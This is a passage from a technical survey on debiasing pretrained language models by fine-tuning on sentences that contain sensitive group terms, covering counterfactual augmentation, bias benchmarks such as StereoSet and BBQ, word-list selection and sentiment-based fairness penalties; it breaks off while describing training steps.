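# Debiasing pretrained models by fine-tuning on examples that contain sensitive terms: what it reduces and where bias shifts

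## Pretrained models, sensitive terms and how bias is scored

Debiasing a pretrained language model means altering it so that it treats social groups more evenly. One family of methods does this with a modest amount of extra training on only those sentences that mention a social group, through words such as "she", "Muslim" or the name of a country. Many sentences in a large corpus mention no group, so this selection reduces the computation needed for training. The assumption is that the sentences that mention a group are also the ones that carry the bias. How well this assumption holds depends a good deal on how one defines and scores bias.

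### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns to predict words in a very large body of text. Causal models such as GPT-2 predict the next word from the words before it. Masked models such as BERT and RoBERTa fill in a blank using the words on both sides. Training a causal model adjusts its weights to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the text, the sum of −log p(word | preceding words) over every position (*Attention Pruning*, 2025). Each time the corpus contains "The nurse said she", a training step makes "she" slightly more probable after "The nurse said". This happens whether a pattern in the text reflects grammar, fact or prejudice, so if "she" follows that phrase far more often than "he", the model learns to give "she" a much higher probability there.

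Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers may fine-tune a model to adapt it to a downstream task, such as classifying biographies by occupation, or to debias it. When debiasing, they often keep training the model to predict words, as in pretraining, and change only the training text. A developer can also debias a model first and then adapt it to a task, but the adaptation may alter the effect of the debiasing.

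Retraining a model from scratch on better text is often impractical, mostly because it is expensive. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) gives the pretraining corpus of RoBERTa as 160 gigabytes and that of GPT-2 as 40, and both are small models by current standards. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) notes that building fairness in during initial training or full fine-tuning requires heavy computation, large datasets and a complete training pipeline. Many users also have no access to the original corpus. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about word embeddings, the fixed word vectors used in older systems. A large company can rebalance its own data before training, while a small one that relies on a public model has to repair it afterwards.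 Because one pretrained model can serve many downstream tasks, repairing it might benefit all of them, though this is disputed.

### Sensitive tokens and counterfactual pairs

In the sentence "The nurse said she was tired," gender is the sensitive attribute, meaning a social characteristic on which someone wants to measure unequal treatment. "She" is a sensitive token, a word on a fixed list that signals one value of that attribute. "Nurse" would also count as a sensitive token on a list for occupations, but a list for gender usually leaves it out. In that case "nurse" is a proxy, a word that correlates with a group without appearing on the list.

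The sensitive-token subset consists of the examples in a corpus that contain at least one sensitive token. If the sensitive tokens are gender words, the subset includes "The nurse said she was tired" but not "The nurse was tired", even though many readers would picture a woman in both.

Swapping the token gives "The nurse said he was tired." The original and the swapped sentence form a counterfactual pair, two texts that are identical except that the sensitive tokens of one group replace those of another. Any difference in how a model handles the two must therefore come from the token. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fairness tests that use such pairs, for example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" and the same sentence ending in "him".

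Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) turns such pairs into training data. A program finds sentences with sensitive tokens and adds a copy of each with the group swapped, so that "he" and "she" occur equally often in the same contexts. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) applied CDA to sentences from English Wikipedia, then further pretrained BERT, GPT-2 and two other models on the result. For religion, they swapped words such as "church" and "mosque". CDA doesn't change the loss function, so the model still learns to predict words, but from more balanced text. A fairness penalty, by contrast, adds a term to the loss that grows when the model treats the two members of a pair differently.

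### Probabilities, generated text and decisions

Bias can appear in a model's word probabilities, in the text it generates or in its decisions on a task, and a debiasing method can change one of these without changing the others. For example, if debiasing moves a model's probabilities after "The nurse said" from 0.8 for "she" and 0.2 for "he" to 0.6 and 0.4, the gap shrinks by two thirds. A system that always outputs the most probable word still writes "she" every time, while one that samples from the probabilities writes "he" twice as often as before. A classifier for job applications built on the same model may not use that prediction at all.

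Researchers usually call bias in the model itself intrinsic and bias in a downstream task extrinsic. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues illustrate extrinsic bias with coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, and a biased system makes more errors on this sentence than on the same sentence with "he".

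Bias in long generated text is especially hard to predict from short tests. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared seven chat-style models on gender and occupation. They used three standard tests, which are short and artificial, and three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for learners of English. The model that was least biased on the short tests was the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than chance. Results from the three writing tasks did not agree much with one another either. Seven models is a small sample for comparing rankings, but the result is a good reason to score generated text directly, for instance with a sentiment-distance score, which compares how positive a model's continuations are across groups.

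### StereoSet

Nadeem and colleagues' StereoSet benchmark has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion, all from crowdworkers in the United States. Each item has a context and three possible continuations: a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and something unrelated. For "Our housekeeper is a…", the continuations might be "Mexican", "American" and "round". In half the items the continuation goes inside a sentence, and in the other half it is the next sentence.

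The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50. A score of 100 means the stereotype wins every time, and 0 means the anti-stereotype does. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful continuation beats the unrelated one, so the ideal is 100. ICAT, short for idealized context association test score, combines them:

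ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

GPT-2 has an LMS of 83.6 and an SS of 56.4 on the test set. Its ICAT uses the smaller of SS and 100 − SS, which is 43.6, and 43.6 / 50 = 0.872. Multiplying by the LMS gives 72.9, which differs from the published 73.0 because of rounding. RoBERTa-base is almost perfectly neutral, with an SS of 50.5, but it is worse at telling meaningful sentences from meaningless ones. Its LMS is only 68.2, so its ICAT is 68.2 × 0.99 = 67.5, lower than GPT-2's.

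Judging a debiasing method by ICAT alone can be misleading. RoBERTa-large has a higher ICAT (68.5) than RoBERTa-base, although its SS of 54.8 is further from neutral, because its better language modelling outweighs the added stereotyping. The formula is also symmetric around an SS of 50, so GPT-2 would have the same ICAT if its SS fell from 56.4 to 43.6 and its LMS stayed the same. A model that ranks continuations at random gets an ideal SS of 50, but its LMS is also 50.

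Average scores also hide large differences between terms in the same domain. In an ensemble of models that Nadeem and colleagues tested, the gender terms "mother" and "grandfather" had SS values of 77.8 and 52.8, respectively.

Comparing LMS across papers can be misleading because the scoring rules differ. Chand and colleagues count an item as a success if *either* meaningful continuation ranks above the unrelated one. Random ranking meets that criterion two-thirds of the time, but it meets the pairwise criterion in *StereoSet* only half the time. This difference does not affect before-and-after comparisons within one paper.

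### BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT

The Bias Benchmark for QA (*BBQ*; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) scores answers instead of probabilities because a difference in likelihood does not always change which answer a model gives. Its 58,492 multiple-choice questions come from templates the team wrote for nine social categories, including age, disability, religion and physical appearance.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) reproduces a typical item, in which two parents are looking for a preschool, and one school has a male teacher and the other a female teacher. The question is "Who is a good preschool teacher?" In the ambiguous version, the context gives no grounds for choosing, so the right answer is "unknown" or an equivalent. The disambiguated version adds that the man has more years of experience and that the woman has had many bad reviews. The right answer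 is then the man, and if a model picks the woman, the stereotype has overridden the stated facts. Every item also comes with the opposite question (who is a *bad* preschool teacher?), which separates a stereotype from a general tendency to pick one label.

The bias score looks only at answers that name a person:

s = 2 × (answers that match the stereotype / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

The bias score s runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no consistent direction. For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues multiply s by (1 − accuracy) because they reason that a biased answer does more harm the more often it occurs. Suppose that, out of 100 ambiguous questions, a model correctly answers "unknown" to 60 and names a person in the other 40, matching the stereotype in 30 of those. Then s = 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5, and the ambiguous score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

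In the original tests, up to 77% of the errors on ambiguous questions followed the stereotype. The models did much better on disambiguated questions, though their accuracy was still up to 3.4 percentage points higher when the right answer fit the stereotype. Both kinds of question matter for debiasing, because a model that learns to answer "unknown" every time gets every ambiguous question right but every disambiguated one wrong.

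Meade and colleagues describe two other measures that often appear in this literature, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT. CrowS-Pairs consists of sentence pairs that differ in the group they mention, such as "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, and the ideal is 50. SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, measures whether, in a model's internal representations, sentences with female words, for example, lie closer to sentences about family than to sentences about careers. An effect size near zero indicates little bias.

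### What is wrong with these benchmarks

Many items in bias benchmarks are defective. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, checked random samples of about 100 items from several benchmarks. The title refers to a StereoSet item, filed under race, in which the context expresses a liking for Norwegian salmon and the continuations describe an exchange student. Only 6% of the sampled within-sentence items in StereoSet, 0% of its next-sentence items and 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items were free of defects. Ignoring typos and clumsy grammar raises these figures only to 10%, 9% and 7%. Other items pair a group with a harmless claim or contrast two unrelated things.

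Blodgett and colleagues also question the ideal score of 50, which neither benchmark justifies in any detail. Nadeem and colleagues partly concede the point with their own example, in which a chef's food is "delicious" in the stereotype and "disgusting" in the anti-stereotype. It is hard to see why a good model should rate these equally.

StereoSet scores may not reflect what training with counterfactual pairs changes. StereoSet keeps the group fixed and varies the attribute, so an item might compare "the mother was caring" with "the mother was mean". Blodgett and colleagues argue that the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than *fathers*, which this item doesn't test. If training made "caring" equally probable after "mother" and "father", but "caring" was still more probable than "mean" after both, StereoSet would still count the preference for "caring" as a stereotype. CrowS-Pairs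 varies the group, which is closer to what such training changes.

Unsurprisingly, the benchmarks disagree. When Meade and colleagues applied CDA for gender to BERT, the StereoSet score improved slightly, from 60.28 to 59.61, but the average SEAT effect size got worse, from 0.620 to 0.722. For GPT-2 without debiasing, SEAT detected no significant gender bias, but the StereoSet score was 62.65.

Bias scores are also noisy. Chat models can give different answers to the same BBQ question on different runs, so *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) averages over 50 random seeds and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) draws ten responses per question. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Studies that use BBQ also define their bias scores differently enough to make direct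 comparison doubtful, according to *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Do internal scores predict behaviour on a task?

The most far-reaching objection is that a model's internal bias scores may have little to do with its bias in downstream tasks. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this with WEAT, the word-level test that SEAT is based on. They decreased and increased the bias of word embeddings, trained coreference and hate-speech systems on each version, and checked whether internal bias and task bias moved together. They mostly did not, although coreference with one embedding method showed a moderate positive correlation. Elsewhere, in both English and Spanish, the correlation was absent, negative or limited to narrow conditions.

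Later work suggests that part of the mismatch between internal and task bias scores comes from how bias is measured. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with internal tests built from the same words as the task data, and found moderate to high correlations for coreference but still little or none for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation fell to r² = 0.025 when the internal score came from a different dataset than the task score.

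*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) went furthest in matching the measures of pretrained and downstream bias, scoring both by how much more often a model selects an occupation when the sentence has a male pronoun than when it has a female one. In four large causal models, bias in the word probabilities correlated at 0.94 or more with bias after prompting. On a question-answering test, the correlations were at least 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. This is strong evidence against the older negative findings, but those came from models that had been trained for a task, whereas prompting leaves the weights unchanged. A correlation across occupations also shows only that the pattern of bias persists, not that reducing bias in the pretrained model reduces it downstream.

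Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) did test that in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, but they used a form of unlearning instead of training on sensitive-token sentences. Their data were tabular records of credit, income and employment, rewritten as text. They reduced the gender gap in the word probabilities of three models and then fine-tuned each as a classifier. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, but one of the exceptions was large. For Llama on German credit data, a measure of the difference in error rates between men and women rose from 0.130 to 0.240.

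Internal scores therefore support narrower claims than people often want to make. If the same items are run on the same model before and after training, a large shift in SS shows that training changed the relative probabilities of those sentences, even though some items are flawed. A claim about hiring or credit needs a test on that task. Small shifts are suspect because a few items can produce them. Chand and colleagues have 78 religion items, so if the model's preference flips on one item, their religion score moves by 1.3 points.

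### Bias that falls, bias that moves and a model that gets worse

Several changes in the model can make its bias score look better after debiasing. The table shows invented numbers for a model whose developer debiased it for gender but not for religion.

| What happened | Gender SS | Religion SS | LMS | Gender ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 60 | 58 | 90 | 72.0 |
| Bias falls | 53 | 58 | 90 | 84.6 |
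| Bias moves past neutrality | 40 | 58 | 90 | 72.0 |
| Bias moves to religion | 53 | 65 | 90 | 84.6 |
| Model gets worse at everything | 51 | 51 | 60 | 58.8 |

The method did what its developer wanted only in the second row. Overcorrection is movement past neutrality, and it can be drastic. When Arzaghi and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the small model Gemma-2, without any term to balance the two answers, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 0.807 to 0.000, and all of it moved to the opposite answer. Spillover is movement to another attribute. The gender columns cannot show it because they are identical in the second and fourth rows.

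The model in the last row has the best gender SS in the table, but it is damaged, and its rankings have drifted towards chance. Meade and colleagues often found milder versions of this, in which StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores improved while language modelling got worse, so they said it was hard to tell whether the debiasing had worked. They also found that debiasing had little effect on performance on a standard set of language-understanding tasks, so a lower language modelling score does not by itself mean that a model is less useful for downstream tasks.

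## Choosing the examples by word lists, ranking and subset size

To extract the sensitive-token subset from a corpus, a developer lists words for each group, searches the corpus for them, decides which matching sentences to keep and balances the groups. Some developers then rank the remaining sentences and train on only a few hundred, or even ten. The model never trains on sentences that the search misses, so mistakes at this stage limit what the training can fix.

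### From a word list to a training set

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, set six requirements for a listed word. It must refer to a group or a member of one, be correct English, belong to only one group, carry no stereotyped association (which rules out "nurse" for women), not be a compound such as "male developer", and not be a personal name. To build a gender list, they asked GPT-4.1 for 300 words per group in each of 15 runs, which produced 1,154 distinct female words and 1,358 male ones. They ranked these by frequency in their corpus and gave the top 324 pairs to a human annotator, who kept 142. The annotator removed "manager" because it does not refer only to men. The annotator also removed "monk" from the list for Buddhism and "parent" from the list for middle age because both were ambiguous.

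A program then splits the corpus into sentences and flags each one that contains a listed word. With exact matching, a search for "woman" misses "women", so the list must include both.

Some flagged sentences aren't worth keeping. For example, a developer who plans to train on swapped pairs may want to drop "She is pregnant", because the male version is nearly always false. A word list can't identify such sentences, so a human reader or another model has to find them.

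The last step is to balance the groups. In the web, news and Wikipedia text that Görge and colleagues used, male words occurred 592,243 times and female words 235,461 times. Their demographic representation score measures imbalance as half the sum of the gaps between each group's share and an equal share. Here the shares are 71.6% and 28.4%, each 21.6 points away from 50%, so the score is (0.216 + 0.216) / 2 = 0.216. Discarding some male sentences, repeating some female ones or adding copies with the gendered words swapped would all lower the score, but only the swapped copies would also even out the contexts in which male and female words appear. A corpus with as many sentences about women as about men scores 0 even if it stereotypes all the women as nurses and all the men as engineers.

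### A small example

Suppose a developer wants every sentence that indicates someone's gender or expresses a gender stereotype. The gender list consists of "he", "his", "she", "her", "man", "woman" and the names "Will" and "May", and the search ignores capital letters.

| Sentence | Listed words | Wanted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said she was tired. | she | yes | correct match |
| Will mended the car while May cooked. | Will, May | yes | correct match |
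| He left his keys at work. | he, his | yes | correct match |
| The committee will meet in May. | will, May | no | false match |
| Ladies cannot park. | none | yes | miss |
| The secretary wept while the engineer fixed the fault. | none | yes | miss |
| The engineer inspected the bridge. | none | no | correctly left out |
| The train was late again. | none | no | correctly left out |

Precision is the share of selected sentences that the developer wanted, here 3/4 = 0.75. Recall is the share of wanted sentences that the search selects, here 3/5 = 0.6. Changes to the list usually raise one and lower the other. Removing the two names raises precision to 2/2 = 1 but lowers recall to 2/5 = 0.4, because the search no longer selects the sentence about the car. Adding "engineer" as a male word lets the search find the sentence about the secretary, which raises recall to 4/5 = 0.8. But the search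 then also selects the sentence about the bridge inspection, and precision falls to 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

False matches do more damage if the next step swaps words. For example, the fourth sentence becomes "The committee may meet in Will." Case-sensitive matching would avoid the false match on the verb "may" but not on the month "May".

In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) hid the gender words in StereoSet sentences, had BERT fill the gaps, and compared its confidence in the two words in each pair on their list, which included the names "Will" and "May". The mean difference was 0.317 for "he" and "she" and 0.316 for "Will" and "May", the second largest. Their version of BERT ignores capital letters, so some of the difference for "Will" and "May" may reflect the verbs "will" and "may" and the month of May rather than gender.

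### Why developers select at all

If a sentence contains no sensitive token, there is nothing to swap, so both members of its counterfactual pair are identical and the fairness penalty is zero. Computing the penalty takes time but doesn't change the model. With CDA, the swapped copy would be a duplicate.

Sensitive tokens can be rare enough that training only on sentences containing them takes far fewer steps. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, collected test contexts from 948,573 sentences of Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, reviews and TV dialogue. They found 15,162 for gender (1.6% of the sentences) and 1,176 for religion (0.12%). Training on these alone would take about one sixtieth of the steps of training on all the sentences for gender, and about one eight-hundredth for religion.

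How much computation selection saves depends on the word list and the attribute. With their 142 pairs, Görge and colleagues flagged 509,658 gender sentences in 50 million tokens of text, about one for every 98 tokens. If a sentence averages 20 to 25 tokens, these sentences make up a fifth to a quarter of the corpus. Skipping the rest still saves a lot of computation, but the subset is no longer tiny. For religion they flagged only 21,912 sentences, which saves more computation but leaves fewer examples to learn from.

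### How lists go wrong

Researchers often reuse word lists from earlier papers without checking them. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias, and 7 of those papers had reused lists from previous bias research. Other common sources were the corpus, psychology experiments and the researchers' own judgement. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) also takes its training corpus and gender words from earlier work.

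Some of the word lists that Antoniak and Mimno found contain the bias they are meant to measure. One for "domestic work" includes "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether a text associates women with housework would partly compare words for women with each other. Lists of names are particularly unreliable. A list of Black surnames and a list of White surnames, both from published work, each include Harris and Robinson. Antoniak and Mimno scored how well an embedding model could separate pairs of lists, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two surname lists scored 0.050, while a list of career words and a list of family words scored 0.933. If a developer used the surname lists to build counterfactual pairs, some swaps might leave the name unchanged.

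The choice of list can also change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno compared several published lists of female words by how closely they associate with unpleasant words in book reviews. The lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels but varied widely in reviews of history and biography. This experiment concerned measurement rather than training, but if lists for the same group give such different results, they will probably also select different training sentences.

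Most gender lists have only two groups. Görge and colleagues, Thakur and colleagues and Liang and colleagues all acknowledge that gender is not binary but treat it as binary for simplicity. Adding non-binary terms is difficult because the most common non-binary pronoun in English is "they", and a search for it would also return every sentence that uses "they" as a plural. Age is similarly difficult because few words refer to only one stage of life. Görge and colleagues ended up with 83 words for young people, 81 for old people and only 19 for the middle-aged.

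Most of this work is also in English. Zhang and colleagues found the same for fairness datasets in general, and noted that languages with grammatical gender pose different problems. Spanish, for example, often omits the subject pronoun, so "dijo" can mean "he said" or "she said" and a pronoun search finds nothing. When a Spanish sentence does mark gender, it may do so on the noun, the article and the adjective, and a program has to change all three to make a grammatical pair.

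Lists are also often short, but how much this matters depends on their purpose. In Görge and colleagues' corpus, adding words beyond the 30 most frequent in each group barely changed the gender imbalance score, because a few pronouns account for many of the matches. Rare words matter more for finding stereotypes, since hostile text often uses slurs that are not on the list. Even a complete list would miss stereotypes that span two sentences, as in Görge and colleagues' example, "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers."

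*RobustDebias* (2026) uses a much longer list from HolisticBias, a dataset with 594 descriptive terms in 13 demographic categories, which expands to about a million sentences. The sentences are generated from templates, so every one contains a listed term, but they have little of the variety of natural text. *RobustDebias* fine-tunes on only a subset of them to limit the amount of training data.

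### Finding sensitive words from embeddings

Liang and colleagues used a short list of words to find more bias-sensitive ones. They began with a few pairs of defining words, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother", and subtracted one word's embedding from the other's in each pair. They used singular value decomposition to find the main directions that these differences share, then projected every candidate word onto those directions. For a single direction v of length 1, the projection of a word w is the dot product e(w) · v, where e(w) is the word's embedding. Words with a large projection count as bias-sensitive because they tend to occur in text about one group more than the other.

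The words ranked highest by projection included "captain", "football" and "macho" for men, "midwife", "diva" and "pregnant" for women, and "terrorists", "civilians" and "rights" for Islam. Five annotators judged the top 100 words for each group and rated 32% of those for Islam as showing severely negative bias. The method picks up some stereotypes, but a high projection alone does not show that an association is harmful.

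Liang and colleagues used these words to adjust GPT-2's predictions while it generated text, not to select training examples. If used for selection, the approach could find sentences such as "The midwife arrived late", which a list of pronouns would miss. But most of the words it finds are proxies with no obvious counterpart to swap in, such as a male equivalent of "midwife" or a female equivalent of "football". A developer could add such sentences to the subset, but would still need ordinary group terms to form counterfactual pairs. The result also depends on the defining words, so some of the problems of fixed lists remain.

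Another option is to train a classifier to recognise biased contexts, but it needs realistic training examples. Liang and colleagues' classifier, trained on template sentences, was 91.4% accurate on templates but only 53.6% accurate on sentences from real corpora. Adding real sentences to its training data raised its accuracy on real sentences to 61.2%, which would still let many errors into a training set.

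### Ranking examples by their importance for fairness

Sentences with sensitive tokens differ in how much the model's behaviour depends on those tokens. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, used this to decide which swapped sentences to train on. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa as classifiers that detect sexist or toxic comments, so this is fine-tuning for a downstream task and not continued pretraining. Their gender equity (GE) score for a sentence s with swapped version s′ is

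GE(s) = ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖₂

where f gives the classifier's raw scores for the two labels. If the scores are (1.0, 0.2) for the original and (0.7, 0.6) for the swapped version, GE = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A sentence without gender words scores 0.

With BERT, "okay king of the Wikipedia Nazis" scored 0.36 and a remark that women drivers are terrible scored 0.10. "Kate you stupid woman!" scored 0.11, but its swapped version was "Kareem you stupid man!" That swap also changes the ethnicity many readers would infer, so the score may not measure gender alone.

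Zayed and colleagues kept a random 30–50% of the original examples and added up to 50% of the swapped ones, starting with those that had the highest GE scores. They tested this on one dataset of tweets and two of online comments. With both models and on all three datasets, the best mix gave fairer classifiers than full CDA on all three fairness measures, with at most half as many training examples. Adding the swapped examples with the lowest scores gave the worst fairness, which is good evidence that the ranking reflects how useful an example is for debiasing.

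The comparison with CDA somewhat favors the method. For each ranking, Zayed and colleagues tried 18 mixes and reported the one that improved fairness most while lowering AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates toxic from harmless comments, by at most 3%. CDA had only one configuration. Random selection, which was tuned with the same search, also did relatively well against CDA, so part of the advantage may come from trying many mixes. For RoBERTa on the Wikipedia comments, two older scores that ignore gender and rank examples by their importance for accuracy raised fairness about as fast as GE.

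The evaluation covered only binary gender, measured fairness on artificial template sentences, and did not check whether the classifiers became less fair to other groups. Because the models were classifiers, it also did not measure bias in word probabilities or generated text.

Ranking the examples also takes compute. Zayed and colleagues computed GE by training the classifier for one pass over the data from each of five random starting points. A full training run takes 15 passes on two of the datasets, so the ranking alone needs about a third as many passes as a run on the original data. Papers on data selection don't always include this extra training in their comparisons. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026), which argues for training on small representative subsets and includes a toy image experiment with balanced groups, acknowledges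 that it leaves out the resources needed to construct the subset.

More general ranking methods try to estimate which training examples caused a given output. A developer could use one to look for the sentences that taught a model to write "she" after "nurse", without a word list. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the most prominent approach, influence functions, by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property in question. The tests covered grammar and factual knowledge, not bias. If the same is true of bias, the ranking would sometimes return sentences that mention no group, and the developer would find it hard to tell whether these were errors or real sources of the bias.

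### How few examples are enough?

Thakur and colleagues reported that ten examples are enough to reduce gender bias in BERT. They picked the passages where the model's confidence differed most between male and female words, and altered those words. In the version that lowered the StereoSet score most, "he" became a phrase such as "he or she". They trained BERT for 30 passes over the data to predict only the altered words.

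Fine-tuning on ten examples is a larger intervention than it sounds. Ten passages from WikiText-2, a Wikipedia dataset, contained 191 listed words on average, so the model made more than 5,000 predictions of gendered phrases over 30 passes. This is still very little training, and its effect on StereoSet was correspondingly small. The gender SS fell from 60.3 to 59.4, while the LMS fell from 84.2 to 80.3. The CrowS-Pairs score improved more, from 57.3 to 54.6.

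Thakur and colleagues also compared the most biased passages with random ones and used StereoSet itself as a second source of training text. The table shows the gender SS after training, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. Without debiasing, the SS was 60.3.

| Examples | WikiText-2, most biased | WikiText-2, random | StereoSet, most biased | StereoSet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
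| 10 | 59.3 (0.7) | 60.6 (0.7) | 58.7 (1.2) | 59.0 (0.9) |
| 50 | 59.2 (1.1) | 59.6 (1.2) | 58.5 (1.2) | 58.5 (0.8) |
| 100 | 59.4 (1.7) | 59.5 (0.4) | 58.1 (1.2) | 57.7 (1.9) |

These numbers don't support their conclusion that choosing the most biased passages consistently works better. Only the gap for ten WikiText-2 passages is larger than the standard deviations, and with 100 StereoSet examples, random selection did slightly better. The lower scores in the StereoSet columns are also less impressive than they look, because the training text came from the same benchmark used to measure bias.

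To make the comparison fair, Thakur and colleagues also limited the competing methods to 100 examples. With this limit, CDA barely changed the SS, which ended at 60.0. The ten altered passages did slightly better, at 59.4. But CDA normally covers a whole corpus, so the limit may put it at a disadvantage, and the comparison cannot show that ten altered passages match CDA at full size.

It is also unclear what the model learns from so few passages. Ten passages can cover only a fraction of the occupations and traits that people associate with gender. Any effect on the others has to come from a general change, such as a lower probability for "she" everywhere. Such a change would reduce the bias after "nurse" but increase it after "engineer". One of the published examples is consistent with this. For a sentence about someone caring and kind but bad at their job, the original model filled in "she"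 and the debiased one filled in "he". Thakur and colleagues present this as a success, but a change in the most likely word does not show that the two probabilities are now close. They did not test the model on downstream tasks, and they say that they do not claim to have reduced gender bias in general.

Recent studies on larger models also use small datasets, though they rarely select them from a corpus. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 500 debiasing examples and 100 general ones. Another language model generated the debiasing examples, each of which corrects a biased statement through step-by-step reasoning. This training alone gave only modest and inconsistent reductions in bias. Having the models revise their own answers, which requires no training, worked much better.

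Other studies report good results with even less data, but they measure different things. *Open-DeBias* (2025) trained small add-on modules for the model DeBERTa and reached a mean accuracy of 82.4% with 200 examples. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), the gains levelled off at about 45 questions, but the method used the questions to find neurons to strengthen, not to fine-tune the model. A developer can't use either number to decide how many sentences with sensitive tokens to select. To decide that, the developer would have to train on subsets of several sizes, compare each with a random subset of the same size, and repeat the runs often enough to detect differences of a point or two.

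## Adding a fairness penalty on the selected text

Further training on sentences with sensitive tokens would not obviously make a model fairer by itself, since those sentences contain the associations the model has already learned. A developer also has to change either the text or the loss. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2019) changes the loss. It continues training on the subset of the corpus that contains sensitive tokens and adds a fairness penalty meant to make the model respond similarly to words such as "accountant" and "designer".

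The goal was to reduce differences in sentiment (how positive or negative a text is). GPT-2 tended to continue the prompt "My friend is a baker, and we" more positively than the same prompt with "accountant".

### Measuring the gap in sentiment

A sentiment classifier scores each continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), so many continuations of one prompt give a distribution of scores. To compare two prompts, one could count how many continuations score above some threshold τ, but the answer would depend on τ. Huang and colleagues therefore average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives the Wasserstein-1 distance:

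W₁ = average over τ of |share of A's scores above τ − share of B's scores above τ|

Suppose three continuations about an accountant score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three about a designer score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8.

| Threshold τ | Accountant, share above τ | Designer, share above τ | Gap | Width of range | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
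| 0.3 to 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.2. When both groups have the same number of scores, a quicker way to get the distance is to sort each list, pair the scores in order and average the differences, which here gives (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.2. The distance also captures differences that comparing means would miss. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 have the same mean as the accountant's scores, but their distance from them is 0.067.

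Huang and colleagues report two averages of this distance, and lower is better for both. Individual fairness is the average over every pair of words in the same sentence template. Group fairness is the average distance between each group's scores and the pooled scores of all groups.

They tested ten countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names, half male and half female. They chose the countries because the model wrote especially positively or negatively about them before debiasing, so the gaps are probably larger than for ten countries picked at random. Each attribute has ten templates, such as "People from Libya are", and the model wrote 1,000 continuations for each completed template. Training did not use the templates, but it targeted the same words that filled them.

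A sentiment classifier can itself be biased against Libya, so Huang and colleagues used three: Google's commercial classifier, one based on BERT, and a count of positive and negative opinion words. The word count is less accurate than the BERT classifier (69.6% against 92.7% on a standard test), but the country's name doesn't affect its score.

### Three training steps

The first step is ordinary pretraining. Huang and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles (the WikiText-103 dataset) and a 708-million-parameter model on about 14.6 million news articles (WMT-19). Both models are very small by current standards.

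Next, they trained a small sentiment classifier for use during debiasing. Its input is the language model's hidden states (the vectors the model computes for each word at each layer) rather than text. They labelled sentences with Google's classifier and kept only the clearly positive or negative ones, which left about 29 million from news and 370,000 from Wikipedia.

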